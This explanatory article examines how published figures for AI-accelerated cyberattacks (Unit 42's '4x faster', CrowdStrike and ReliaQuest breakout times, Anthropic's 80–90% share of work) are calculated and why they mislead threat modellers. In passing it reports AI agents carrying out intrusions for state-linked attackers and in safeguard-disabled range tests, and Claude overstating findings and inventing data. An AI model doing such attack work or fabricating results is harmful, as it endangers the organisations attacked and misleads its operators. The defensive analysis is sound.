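# Why unverified speed-up figures for AI-assisted cyberattacks are hard to use in threat modelling

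## What are these speed-up figures, and why would a threat model need one?

A speed-up figure for AI-assisted cyberattacks is a number for how much faster attackers work when they use artificial intelligence. Security companies and the trade press published many of these figures in 2026. Most were either a percentage for a single activity, such as "40% faster recon" (reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target before or during an attack), or a multiplier for attacks as a whole, such as "4x faster". Some publishers also advise defenders to put the number into their threat models, which are structured accounts of who might attack an organisation, how, and which defences matter.

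Unit 42, an arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. On 17 February, the company announced Unit 42's annual report, the *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), in a post with "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in its title. Lower down in the post, the company limits the claim to the fastest cases its staff investigated, in which attackers went from first access to the theft of data in 72 minutes, and lists the finding under the words "AI Is Compressing the Attack Timeline". In an executive summary of the same report, it left out that limit and wrote that "Attacks are 4x faster".

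Repeated searches of the web, the news and the research literature found no publication containing the words "40% faster recon". A few come close. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing from a company that runs hacking competitions, reports that mid-ranked teams using AI worked "40–70% faster", but those teams were solving competition puzzles. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*, the security firm ReliaQuest found that breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another system, averaged 34 minutes in 2025, 29% quicker than the year before, but this step comes well after reconnaissance. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, identifies reconnaissance as one of the places where AI's help is most visible, but gives no multiplier. "40% faster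 recon" is therefore best read as a type of claim, a precise-looking percentage for one step of an attack, with no study behind it that a reader can look up.

### The attack chain

Defenders describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a sequence of steps from reconnaissance to the final harm. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's study of AI models as attackers, divides the chain into seven steps. Suppose a gang wants to extort money from a manufacturer. It reads employees' online profiles and scans the company's websites (reconnaissance), then tricks a payroll clerk into opening a file that gives the gang access to her laptop (initial access). It installs a program that will survive a restart (foothold), copies the passwords stored on the laptop (credential access) and uses one of them to gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation). It then moves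 to the file servers (lateral movement) and takes over the system that manages every account in the company, which lets it steal or lock almost anything (the objective).

Other schemes divide the chain into more stages, such as the 14 in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mapped 832 accounts it had banned for misuse onto that catalogue and found attackers using AI at all 14 stages.

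Saving time at one step of an attack does not shorten the whole attack by the same proportion, and the two phrases above describe almost separate parts of it. Reconnaissance mostly happens before the break-in, much of it on public websites that the victim cannot monitor. The 72 minutes behind "4X faster" begin at first access, so they exclude the time the attackers had already spent choosing and studying their victim. A threat modeller therefore cannot average the two figures or use one to check the other.

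### Why a model needs a speed

A threat model can be written entirely in words. The manufacturer's might list extortion gangs as the most likely attackers, stolen passwords as their most likely way in, and the backups as what most needs protection. A risk model is a threat model with numbers that estimate how often attacks succeed and what they cost. Speed matters in a risk model because any defence depends partly on defenders acting faster than attackers.

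Patching is the clearest example. When a software maker announces a flaw, its customers have to install the fix before somebody exploits the flaw, and according to CSIS attackers now begin scanning for newly announced flaws within minutes. A company that gives itself two weeks to patch is assuming that most attackers will need longer to reach it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) evidently thinks such assumptions need revisiting. It wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants IT teams to patch in hours.

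Containment also depends on whether the security team acts before the intruder succeeds. If an intruder needs five hours to reach the manufacturer's data and the team needs three to notice and shut the intruder out, the theft fails. If the intruder works four times as fast, the five hours become 75 minutes and the same team responds too late. Unit 42 therefore recommends automating containment so that a response takes minutes instead of hours, in recommendations reproduced in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

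Staffing depends on both, because an organisation has to decide whether someone should be on duty at three in the morning, how many alerts one analyst can handle, and which attacks the team should rehearse. Hack The Box advises security chiefs to build the multiplier from its competition into their attack exercises. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* repeated the advice and added that response windows built around human-only attackers will underestimate the threat.

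Responding faster costs money, and a hurried patch can break a working system, so a defender would want to know how much AI speeds up attacks. A speed-up of 1.5 might justify a tighter patching schedule, while a speed-up of 4 might justify a night shift or software that disconnects machines without human approval.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, raises a good objection to using these figures at all. It points out that self-spreading malicious programs moved at machine speed long before today's AI, and it regards the present talk of machine speed as vendors' marketing. It also argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are old and need no AI. It is largely right about the defences. A barrier between the office network and the factory floor, of the kind CSIS also recommends, obstructs fast and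 slow intruders alike, and nobody needs a speed-up figure to justify building it. The point about earlier malicious programs is less decisive, because a worm repeats a fixed routine on every machine it meets. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* describes attacks that sophisticated groups tailor heavily to each victim and that still need little attention from a human operator. A speed figure therefore has a narrower use than its publishers suggest, but it is useful where a defence works only by being quicker than the attacker.

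Defenders have the same trouble with their own speed-up figures. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions), needs a figure for how much time AI saves analysts, but finds no standard benchmark for it. Published studies report savings of about 14% in customer support and between 26% and 56% in software development, while one controlled trial found experienced developers 19% slower with AI. The model therefore uses a single ratio for all tasks, roles and degrees of severity, and relies on the published studies only to set the ratio's bounds. Organisations can at least time their own staff, which they cannot do with attackers.

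### Where the figures come from

Figures about attackers come from five kinds of source, and each has its own field of view.

Investigators piece together incident records after real break-ins. Unit 42's and ReliaQuest's figures both come from such records. The records show what real criminals did against real defences, and often how many hours passed between first access and theft. They seldom show what software the criminals ran on their own computers, or reconnaissance that left no trace with the victim. Coker reports Microsoft's recent claim that AI has compressed parts of the attack chain from "days to minutes". That claim concerns the period after a compromise, when traces are easiest to find.

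Competitions time many teams on identical tasks. In November 2025, Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human teams on 36 challenges over 72 hours. The organisers can see exactly who solved each challenge and when, but they cannot easily tell whether the teams using AI were better to begin with.

A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning the AI at random. This makes it the best way to isolate the effect of AI access, at least for the people, tasks and models in the trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 157 participants at the research organisation RAND. Some trials measure output instead of speed. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 penetration testers (people whom organisations authorise to attack their systems)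 by experience and gave one of each pair an AI assistant. Everyone had eight hours, and the researchers counted the weaknesses each person found. Such a result shows how much more people get done in a working day, which does not convert directly into how much sooner they would have finished a given job.

Demonstrations show that something is possible, and sometimes how long it took. Huq and Sancho, in *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, describe how AI automates the profiling of targets from public information. Of all the sources here, theirs comes closest to timing reconnaissance itself. Calculating a speed-up from the thirty minutes would also require the time a person needs to build the same profile by hand.

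The remaining kind is opinion, which can convey what informed people expect or have noticed in their work but varies a great deal in quality. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Its view of the direction of change deserves some weight because the agency handles national incidents. Splunk's *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies*, from a maker of security-monitoring software, calls this a turning point "because attackers became faster". In Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*, one chief executive warns of attackers who move "at machine speed". A correction at the foot of the article says his analysis was based on conversations with peers, not on his own use of the model.

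### What "unverified" means

People use "unverified" for quite different situations, and it helps to think of it in degrees.

Speed-up figures with no published method are the weakest, because the reader can't find out what anyone timed. Some at least come with a named source, but "40% faster recon" has neither a method nor a source.

Many figures come with part of a method. Hack The Box's briefing ends with one paragraph on method, which gives the number of teams and explains that the speed comparison uses median solve times among the teams that solved each challenge. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which gives the "4X faster" figure, has a methodology section, but that doesn't necessarily mean the method can support the sentence "AI made attacks four times faster".

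Other figures have a published method, but no independent group has reproduced them. A trial such as that of Aguirre and colleagues belongs in this category, however careful its design, until another team repeats it with different participants and gets a similar result. Being unreplicated is a much less serious defect than having no published method, because critics can still examine and challenge the design.

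If a speed-up figure comes without a method, there is little reason to believe that particular number, but the missing method isn't evidence that the true speed-up is zero. A defender who discards every unsourced multiplier and plans for attackers to work at their old pace is also making an unsupported assumption.

### How much faster, for whom and at what

It would also be a poor assumption, because AI agents can now carry out substantial attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every completed run without human help. The range had stronger security controls than an earlier one that an AI model first completed in the spring, and its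 builders had not deliberately planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed at every attempt. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Those conditions make it hard to predict how the models would fare against an alert company, but the results leave little doubt that they can carry out this kind of attack.

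Criminals are using AI agents as well. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in late November that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the agency noted that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. CSIS had earlier called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational", a judgement that now looks dated.

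It is still unclear how much faster AI makes an attacker, which attackers gain, and at which steps. There are informed views on the last two questions. CSIS, drawing on the security firm CrowdStrike, expects the largest gains among moderately resourced groups, which have the skill to check an AI's output but have lacked the resources to work at scale. It sees the effect most clearly in reconnaissance and in phishing, the sending of deceptive messages. The size of the gain is harder to estimate. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the institute's range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Turning that into a speed-up factor requires knowing how long human attackers would need for the same network, which would differ between a novice, a criminal gang and a state intelligence service.

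## What does "40% faster" or "4x faster" actually say?

Both phrases compare the time some piece of work used to take with the time it takes now. One way to compare them is to divide, which gives the speed-up factor:

S = old time / new time

A job that took eight hours and now takes two has S = 4. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the same ratio under the name "time savings factor". The alternative is to ask what share of the old time has disappeared:

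time saved = 1 − 1/S

Working at four times the speed cuts the time for the same job by 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A reader can't tell from the word "faster" which calculation the writer did. For a task that used to take ten hours, the possible readings are as follows.

| Wording | Reading | S | Time saved | Ten-hour task now takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40% faster" | 40% more work per hour | 1.40 | 29% | 7 h 9 min |
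| "40% faster" | 40% less time | 1.67 | 40% | 6 h |
| "4x faster" | four times the old speed | 4 | 75% | 2 h 30 min |
| "4x faster" | the old speed plus four times as much again | 5 | 80% | 2 h |

Few people intend the last reading, so multipliers are fairly clear. Percentages are ambiguous, and the two readings differ more as the percentage rises. "10% faster" means S = 1.10 or S = 1.11, a negligible difference, but "75% faster" means S = 1.75 or S = 4. Above 100%, only the rate reading is possible, because nobody can save more than 100% of the time.

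Multipliers have the different drawback of making late gains look large. Going from S = 4 to S = 10 takes only another 90 minutes off the ten-hour task.

### Two companies, one starting point

On 24 February 2026, two security companies published new averages for breakout time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, "a 65% increase in speed from 2024". ReliaQuest (2026) reported an average of 34 minutes, 29% quicker than the year before. A reader who compares 65% with 29% is likely to conclude that CrowdStrike saw more than twice the acceleration.

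Most of that gap comes from how the two companies calculated their percentages. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) and ReliaQuest's *Speed of Cyber-Attacks Increased in 2024* (2025) both gave an average of 48 minutes for 2024. CrowdStrike divided the old time by the new one (48/29, or about 1.65) to get a 65% increase in rate. ReliaQuest divided the 14-minute reduction by 48 to get a 29% decrease in time. CrowdStrike's figure would be 40% by ReliaQuest's method, and ReliaQuest's would be 41% by CrowdStrike's. "About 40% faster" could therefore describe a drop from 48 minutes to either 29 or 34.

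The remaining five-minute difference is real and may come from the cases each company counted. CrowdStrike's average covers intrusions by criminals, while ReliaQuest's covers its customers' incidents. ReliaQuest investigated thousands of these in 2025, according to *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026). The two sets of attacks share a starting point of 48 minutes by coincidence.

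The choice of statistic can matter even more than the choice of formula. ReliaQuest's announcement opens with attackers moving "85% faster", which compares the single quickest breakout of each year, 27 minutes in 2024 and 4 minutes in 2025 (S = 6.75). The quickest theft of data in ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) fell from 4 hours 29 minutes to 6 minutes (S = 45). One company's data for the same two years support speed-ups of 1.4, nearly 7 and 45, all correctly calculated. The average is the most useful of these to a defender, because the quickest time depends on one incident, and a company that investigates more incidents will tend to find a faster one even if attackers in general have not changed.

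### Averaging over several tasks

Attackers do many kinds of work, and a single speed-up figure depends on how the researcher combines them. Suppose AI cuts the time a gang takes to write a deceptive email from 70 minutes to 10 (S = 7) but makes no difference to the 8 hours 50 minutes it spends getting to the file servers (S = 1). The average of 7 and 1 is 4, so a researcher could truthfully report an average speed-up of "4x". But the whole job now takes nine hours instead of ten, so S calculated from total times is 1.11.

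The two answers differ because averaging the ratios gives the email as much weight as the work inside the network, while adding up the times weights each task by its length. Averaging ratios can also produce a contradiction. If AI makes one task four times faster and another four times slower, the average speed-up is about 2.1 both for adopting AI and for giving it up. Amaral (2024), in *Effective Communication of Scientific Results*, calls the misuse of the arithmetic average "a pernicious error" in the computing literature.

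Specialists in computer performance have argued for decades about which average to use. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the choice should depend on what one wants to know, and notes that most papers at a leading computer architecture conference in 2023 did not specify which average they used. A network defender usually wants to know the total time, because the steps of an intrusion mostly happen in sequence and the defender has until the last one ends to respond.

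Real data show the same problem. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's controlled trial, which found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. That 19% is a geometric mean, which gives equal percentage changes the same weight on short and long tasks. Comparing average times instead gives a slowdown of 24%, or 34% without correcting for the longer tasks that chance had put in the AI group. Lijo also constructs a case in which AI raises the geometric mean time by about 10% but reduces total hours by about 10%. None of these averages shows how often AI helped. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the trial's data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

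### Volume, labour, success and share of work

Some figures that sound like speed measure something else, such as the share of work done by AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work.

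The attackers' software set Claude to work on several targets in parallel, which raises throughput, the number of attacks completed in a given period. If a gang needs ten hours per company and AI lets it attack four companies at once, it completes four times as many attacks in the same time, but each victim still has ten hours to notice. Counts of attacks also measure throughput. CrowdStrike's announcement pairs the fall in breakout time with an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks", which a post accompanying its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) defines as the number of attacks by adversaries who use AI. Saving time doesn't necessarily increase output. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the correlation between the time people saved with AI and the change in their output was 0.008, effectively zero. Criminals may well use the time they save differently from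 the people surveyed, because they earn by results.

Labour time can also differ from clock time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Suppose a skilled person would have needed four hours to do this by hand, and Claude also took four. The attackers' labour falls from 240 minutes to 10, a speed-up of 24, but the attack takes almost the same amount of clock time. Labour time limits how many attacks a group can carry out, while clock time affects whether the security team can respond before the intruder finishes. METR's time savings factor measures labour time, because it uses the messages people typed to estimate how many hours they spent working. In another note a week later, METR (2026) warned that its measurements of time per task had become unreliable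 for programmers who run several agents at once.

A higher success rate can also look like a speed-up. If every attempt takes ten hours and AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the hours spent per successful break-in fall from 100 to 50, although no attempt is faster. A lower success rate can likewise hide a real speed-up. Lijo discusses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 without it, so S was 1.44. But they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 84.5% without it. Dividing time by success rate gives about 44 minutes per correct answer with AI and 45 without, so the speed-up almost disappears. Attackers face a similar problem when their AI makes mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes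 invented data, so the operators had to check its output.

The remaining figure, 80–90%, is a share of work. If AI did 90% of an attack, the attack would go ten times faster only if the AI worked instantly. In a ten-hour job, the AI would take over work that takes people nine hours. If it needs one hour for that work, the job takes two hours and S is 5. If it needs nine, the job still takes ten. If it needs 18, the job takes 19 hours, even though the attackers save nine hours of labour.

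Even the ceiling assumes that Anthropic measured the share in hours of human work, but it did not publish a unit. It inferred the share from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In the full report, the 80–90% refers to "tactical work"; in Anthropic's web summary of the same title, it refers to the whole campaign. PC Gamer noted the mismatch in *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* but could not tell whether it was deliberate. The difference matters because people chose the targets and built the attack software, which are parts of the campaign but not obviously tactical work. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so it presumably had to guess how many hours the operators spent working without it.

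Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. A specialist quoted by The Stack complained that little of the report could be verified. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure, partly because it was still hard to link the phases of an attack without human checking, and argued that existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial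 but thought the critics were missing the point, which was that an AI was largely directing them.

Wilkes has the stronger argument about capability. A year later, models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without human help, so the difficulty of linking phases is no longer a strong objection. Mitrokotsa's remark about scripts has held up better because it concerns the baseline. State-backed groups were automating their work long before Claude, and a speed-up over a person typing commands could be far larger than a speed-up over the same person using good scripts.

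Anthropic did make claims about speed in its web summary, but it gave no human time for comparison. It wrote that Claude did the reconnaissance in "a fraction of the time" a human team would have needed. It also wrote that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. Both figures describe activity more than progress, since ordinary scanning software also sends requests faster than anyone can type. The 80–90% figure is reasonable evidence that AI did much of the hands-on work and saved the attackers a lot of labour, but we can't derive a value for S from it.

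### What a reader needs to know about a figure

Lijo asks anyone who reports a time saving to name the type of average and the tasks and workers it covers. A figure about attackers needs a little more information. CrowdStrike's 65% is a fair test because the company supplies most of what a reader needs.

| Item | CrowdStrike's 65% |
|---|---|
| Task: where the clock starts and stops | From first access to the first move onto another system |
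| Statistic: average, median, fastest quarter or record | Average |
| Unit: rate or time saved, clock or labour | Increase in rate, on the clock |
| Baseline: the people, tools and period on the other side | Intrusions in 2024, whatever tools the attackers used |
| Population: whose attacks | Criminal intrusions in CrowdStrike's records |
| Date: when the attacks took place | 2025 |

The phrase "40% faster recon" names only the task, and only loosely, since reconnaissance can mean a ten-minute scan or a week spent studying a company's staff. The date of a speed-up figure deserves more attention than it usually gets. CrowdStrike's figure describes attackers in 2025, before the release of the models that broke into the institute's network.

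The main limitation of the 65% figure is its baseline. CrowdStrike compared one year with the year before, when some attackers were already using AI and breakout times were already falling. It did not compare attackers with AI to attackers without it.

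## How was "4x faster" obtained from incident records, and was AI the cause?

Unit 42's "4x faster" also compares one year with the year before. It is based on time to exfiltration, which runs from the first compromise to the confirmed theft of data. Unit 42 put the first quartile, the time within which the fastest quarter of thefts finished, at 285 minutes for 2024 and 72 minutes for 2025, a ratio of 3.96.

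The slowest of what Palo Alto Networks called "the fastest cases" took 72 minutes. In 2025, 22% of the thefts took less than an hour, and about three quarters took longer than 72 minutes.

### The typical theft

The 2026 report also gives a median of two days but doesn't compare it with the 2024 median, which Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) puts at "about two days". Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024) gives two days for 2023 and nine days for 2021.

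| Time to exfiltration in Unit 42's cases | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | under 15 hours | – | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Median | 9 days | 2 days | about 2 days | 2 days |
| Share under one hour | – | – | 19% | 22% |

The speed-up factor is therefore about 4 at the first quartile and about 1 at the median. Rounding could hide a modest change in the median, such as a fall from 2.4 days to 1.6, but not a fourfold speed-up, which would have reduced it to half a day.

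The median fell sharply between 2021 and 2023 but has hardly moved since, although AI models have improved greatly in that time. But the first quartile fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year from 2021 to 2024 and then by a factor of nearly 4 in 2025, so something may well have changed among the quickest thefts that year.

### How few cases it takes

In 2024, 19% of thefts took less than an hour and 25% took less than 285 minutes, so only about 6% fell between those two times. With so few cases in that range, a small change in a few of them moves the quartile a long way.

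If 100 thefts from 2024 are ranked from fastest to slowest, the 19th takes just under an hour and the 25th, which marks the first quartile, takes 285 minutes. If three of the slow thefts had taken half an hour instead, the old 22nd theft would become the 25th. The first quartile would then drop to about 170 minutes, assuming the times between the 19th and 25th thefts were evenly spaced. If six slow thefts had taken half an hour, it would drop to just under an hour, even though the other 94 thefts took as long as before.

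The published figures also show that a quarter of thefts in 2025 finished within 72 minutes, compared with at least 19% in 2024. The change behind "4x faster" is therefore at most about six more thefts in every hundred finishing within 72 minutes, which few readers would guess from the headline.

Chance could account for some of the speed-up. Unit 42 says it handled more than 500 incidents for the earlier report and more than 750 for the later one, but it doesn't say how many had a known time to exfiltration. That number must be smaller, because many incidents involve no theft. Even among extortion cases, attackers stole data in only 57% in 2025.

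Even if all 500 and all 750 incidents had known times and both groups were random samples, a difference as large as the one between 19% and 22% would turn up by chance about one time in five. The first quartile is also uncertain. With 200 timed thefts in 2024, the usual 95% margin around "a quarter of cases" would run from 19% to 31%. The lower end corresponds to one hour, so the true first quartile for 2024 could have been anywhere from about an hour upwards, which includes 72 minutes. With 1,000 timed thefts, 72 minutes would probably fall outside the margin. Unit 42 could settle much of this by publishing the number of timed thefts for each year.

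### Which thefts Unit 42 counted

Unit 42 is fairly open about the limits of its sample. Its clients called for help when their own security teams could no longer handle an incident, and they tend increasingly to be larger organisations with more mature security. Unit 42 also emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, which for some topics meant using a smaller part of the data. It doesn't say which topics, so readers can't tell whether speed was one of them. If it was, the emphasis would matter a good deal, because faster theft is one of the trends Unit 42 set out to describe.

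The mix of clients also changed between the two reports. US-based organisations fell from about 80% of the sample to about 65%, and the number of countries represented rose from 38 to more than 50.

The periods being compared are also unclear. Unit 42 labels the comparison as calendar year 2024 against calendar year 2025, but the cases in its 2026 report run from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. The earlier report covered October 2023 to December 2024, so the last three months of 2024 fall within both. If Unit 42 sorted its cases by calendar year, it compared twelve months of 2024 with at most nine months of 2025. If it used the reporting periods, the same three months appear on both sides and make the difference look smaller than it was.

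Only completed thefts have a time to exfiltration, so the first quartile can also fall because defenders get better at interrupting slow intruders. If they had stopped the slowest 24 of the 100 thefts of 2024 discussed above, 76 would remain. A quarter of 76 is 19, and the 19th fastest theft took just under an hour. The first quartile would therefore fall from 285 minutes to less than 60 without any attacker speeding up.

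Defenders may have improved. Dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before the victim notices, fell in Unit 42's cases from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. But stopping the slowest thefts would also have lowered the median time to theft, which stayed at about two days, so better defence can explain at most part of the change.

### The 25-minute simulation

Unit 42 had published a much larger multiplier a year earlier. It simulated a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's files for money), using generative AI at every stage, and reached exfiltration in 25 minutes. It called this "about 100 times faster" than the two-day median in its real cases. The 2026 report repeats the 25-minute figure and presents the fall in the first quartile as the same acceleration in real incidents.

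The attacks behind the two-day and 25-minute figures differ in much more than the use of AI. The two days come from criminals in unfamiliar company networks, who may stop to sleep, wait for a partner or spend a day looking for files worth stealing. The 25 minutes come from professional researchers in a laboratory. A fair baseline would have been the same researchers attacking the same network without AI.

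The median is also an odd comparison for a deliberately fast attack. Nearly a fifth of real thefts in 2024 took less than an hour, and the simulated attack was about 11 times faster than that year's first quartile, compared with 100 times faster than the median. The simulation does show that people using AI could carry out such an attack in 25 minutes with models from early 2025 or before. Today's models are far stronger, so defenders should not treat 25 minutes as a lower limit.

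### The step from "faster" to "because of AI"

Unit 42 acknowledges that much of attackers' AI use takes place on their own systems, "beyond our ability to directly observe", so it looks for indirect signs. In one ransomware case it recovered scripts with unusually thorough comments, several variants built from one template, and neat fallback routines for failed steps. In an extortion case the criminals' replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and response time. AI plausibly explains both, but a careful programmer, or a kit bought from one, could leave the same signs in the code, and a gang with good templates could write the same replies.

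Much of the AI use that Unit 42 describes also falls outside the 72 minutes, since reconnaissance and phishing come before them and ransom negotiations come after. In one case, an unskilled criminal stole sensitive data, asked an AI model how to extort money with it, and then recorded a threat by reading the AI's words off a screen. AI helped him word the threat but can't have sped up the theft, because he already had the data. The ransomware scripts are more relevant, since the attackers used them to move through the network.

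Unit 42's own specialists are more cautious than the headline. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a later commentary on the 2026 report, senior director of threat intelligence Andy Piazza describes AI-enabled campaigns as nascent and without major impact so far. He sees no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities and thinks hype makes such campaigns look more common than they are. His colleague Richard Emerson gives AI more weight, describing a case in which an AI agent worked through an extortion operation from end to end, though not entirely on its own, and shortened it considerably. The two accounts are compatible because Piazza was talking mainly about what attackers can do, not how fast they do it. Still, it would be strange for him to say that AI-enabled campaigns had had no major impact if AI had made the fastest quarter of thefts four times faster.

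### Breakout times before ChatGPT

Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, made the best-known case against the claim that AI caused the speed-up in September 2026. He uses a graph of breakout times that CrowdStrike published alongside its warnings about AI. The graph begins in 2021 and shows the times already falling steadily before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He concludes that attackers are getting faster, but that there is little evidence that generative AI is the reason. He also looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times in AI-driven and human attacks, and found only marketing articles that did not show their methods.

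The average breakout time in CrowdStrike's data rose from 2017 to 2019 before it fell. According to TechTarget, it was 1 hour 58 minutes in 2017 and 4 hours 37 minutes in 2018. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) put it at 9 hours for 2019. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021) reported 4 hours 28 minutes for 2020. By 2024, the average had fallen to 48 minutes.

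The early rises in the average probably did not mean that attackers had become slower. In 2018, CrowdStrike found that Russian state groups took about 19 minutes on average, North Korean groups 2 hours 20 minutes, and ordinary criminals 9 hours 42 minutes. The average nearly doubled in 2019, which CrowdStrike attributed entirely to seeing many more criminal attacks. The state groups' own times showed no major change. SC Media reported two possible reasons for the earlier rise, an increase in slower attackers and the installation of better security software by more organisations.

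Looking only at criminals removes that effect. Their average time fell from 9 hours 42 minutes in 2018 to 48 minutes in 2024, a factor of 12 in six years, or about 1.5 a year. CrowdStrike's 65% increase for 2025 is a factor of 1.65, which suggests that 2025 was only a little faster than expected from the trend. The comparison is rough because CrowdStrike's customers and methods have changed since 2018.

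Hutchins's argument shows that we can't conclude AI made attackers faster just because they got faster. It gives weaker support to the claim that AI played no part. Each year's gain needs its own explanation, because the causes can change while the trend stays smooth. For example, criminals may have gained speed in 2021 by buying access from specialists and in 2025 by using AI.

### What else changed

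Any explanation for Unit 42's figure other than AI must involve something that changed between 2024 and 2025 and affected the quickest thefts more than the typical one.

Stolen logins are the most promising explanation for the speed-up, because an intruder who signs in as an employee can skip several steps of the attack chain. Identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and accounts with too many rights, played a material part in nearly 90% of Unit 42's investigations in 2025. The use of stolen logins has been growing for years. CrowdStrike classed 40% of attacks as malware-free in 2018 and 51% in 2019. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 were malware-free, with attackers relying on valid credentials and trusted connections, though the company's counting method may have changed over that period.

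Online business software makes this kind of theft especially quick. In one of Unit 42's cases, attackers used access tokens taken from a compromised sales tool to enter customers' Salesforce accounts, so they reached the data without having to cross an office network. Data from such services was relevant to 18% of Unit 42's cases in 2024 and 23% in 2025. That rise of five percentage points is close to the six extra quick thefts per hundred that would produce the whole "4x". Unit 42 doesn't publish times by type of case, so the match may be a coincidence, but an ordinary change in the mix of cases could explain the figure.

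Extortion gangs also encrypted victims' files less often, in 78% of Unit 42's extortion cases in 2025, down from 92% in 2024. Locking every machine requires control of most of the network, but a gang that only wants files to threaten the victim with can take what it finds and leave.

Hand-offs between criminal groups have sped up even more. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access on to others. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is a speed-up of over 1,300 times, far larger than anything vendors claim for AI. The time fell because of a business arrangement in which the first group now installs the second group's preferred software during the break-in, so there is nothing left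 to hand over. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 30% of ransomware intrusions in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, twice the share of the year before.

Scripts are harder to classify. Hutchins argues that attackers usually spread from one infected laptop to a whole network in such similar ways that a simple script could do it, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough. If so, a script and AI could both contribute to the same fast attack. A criminal who would never have spent a month writing such a script might ask an AI model for one, and the script would then run quickly without any AI in the victim's network.

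Better record-keeping can also change the figures, even if attackers behave as before. Companies often keep their logs for only 90 days. Mandiant found that intruders using one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, stayed for an average of 393 days, by which time the evidence of how they got in was usually gone. An investigator then has to measure from the earliest surviving trace or leave the case out. When companies keep logs for longer, or monitor systems they used to ignore, the measured times can rise or fall.

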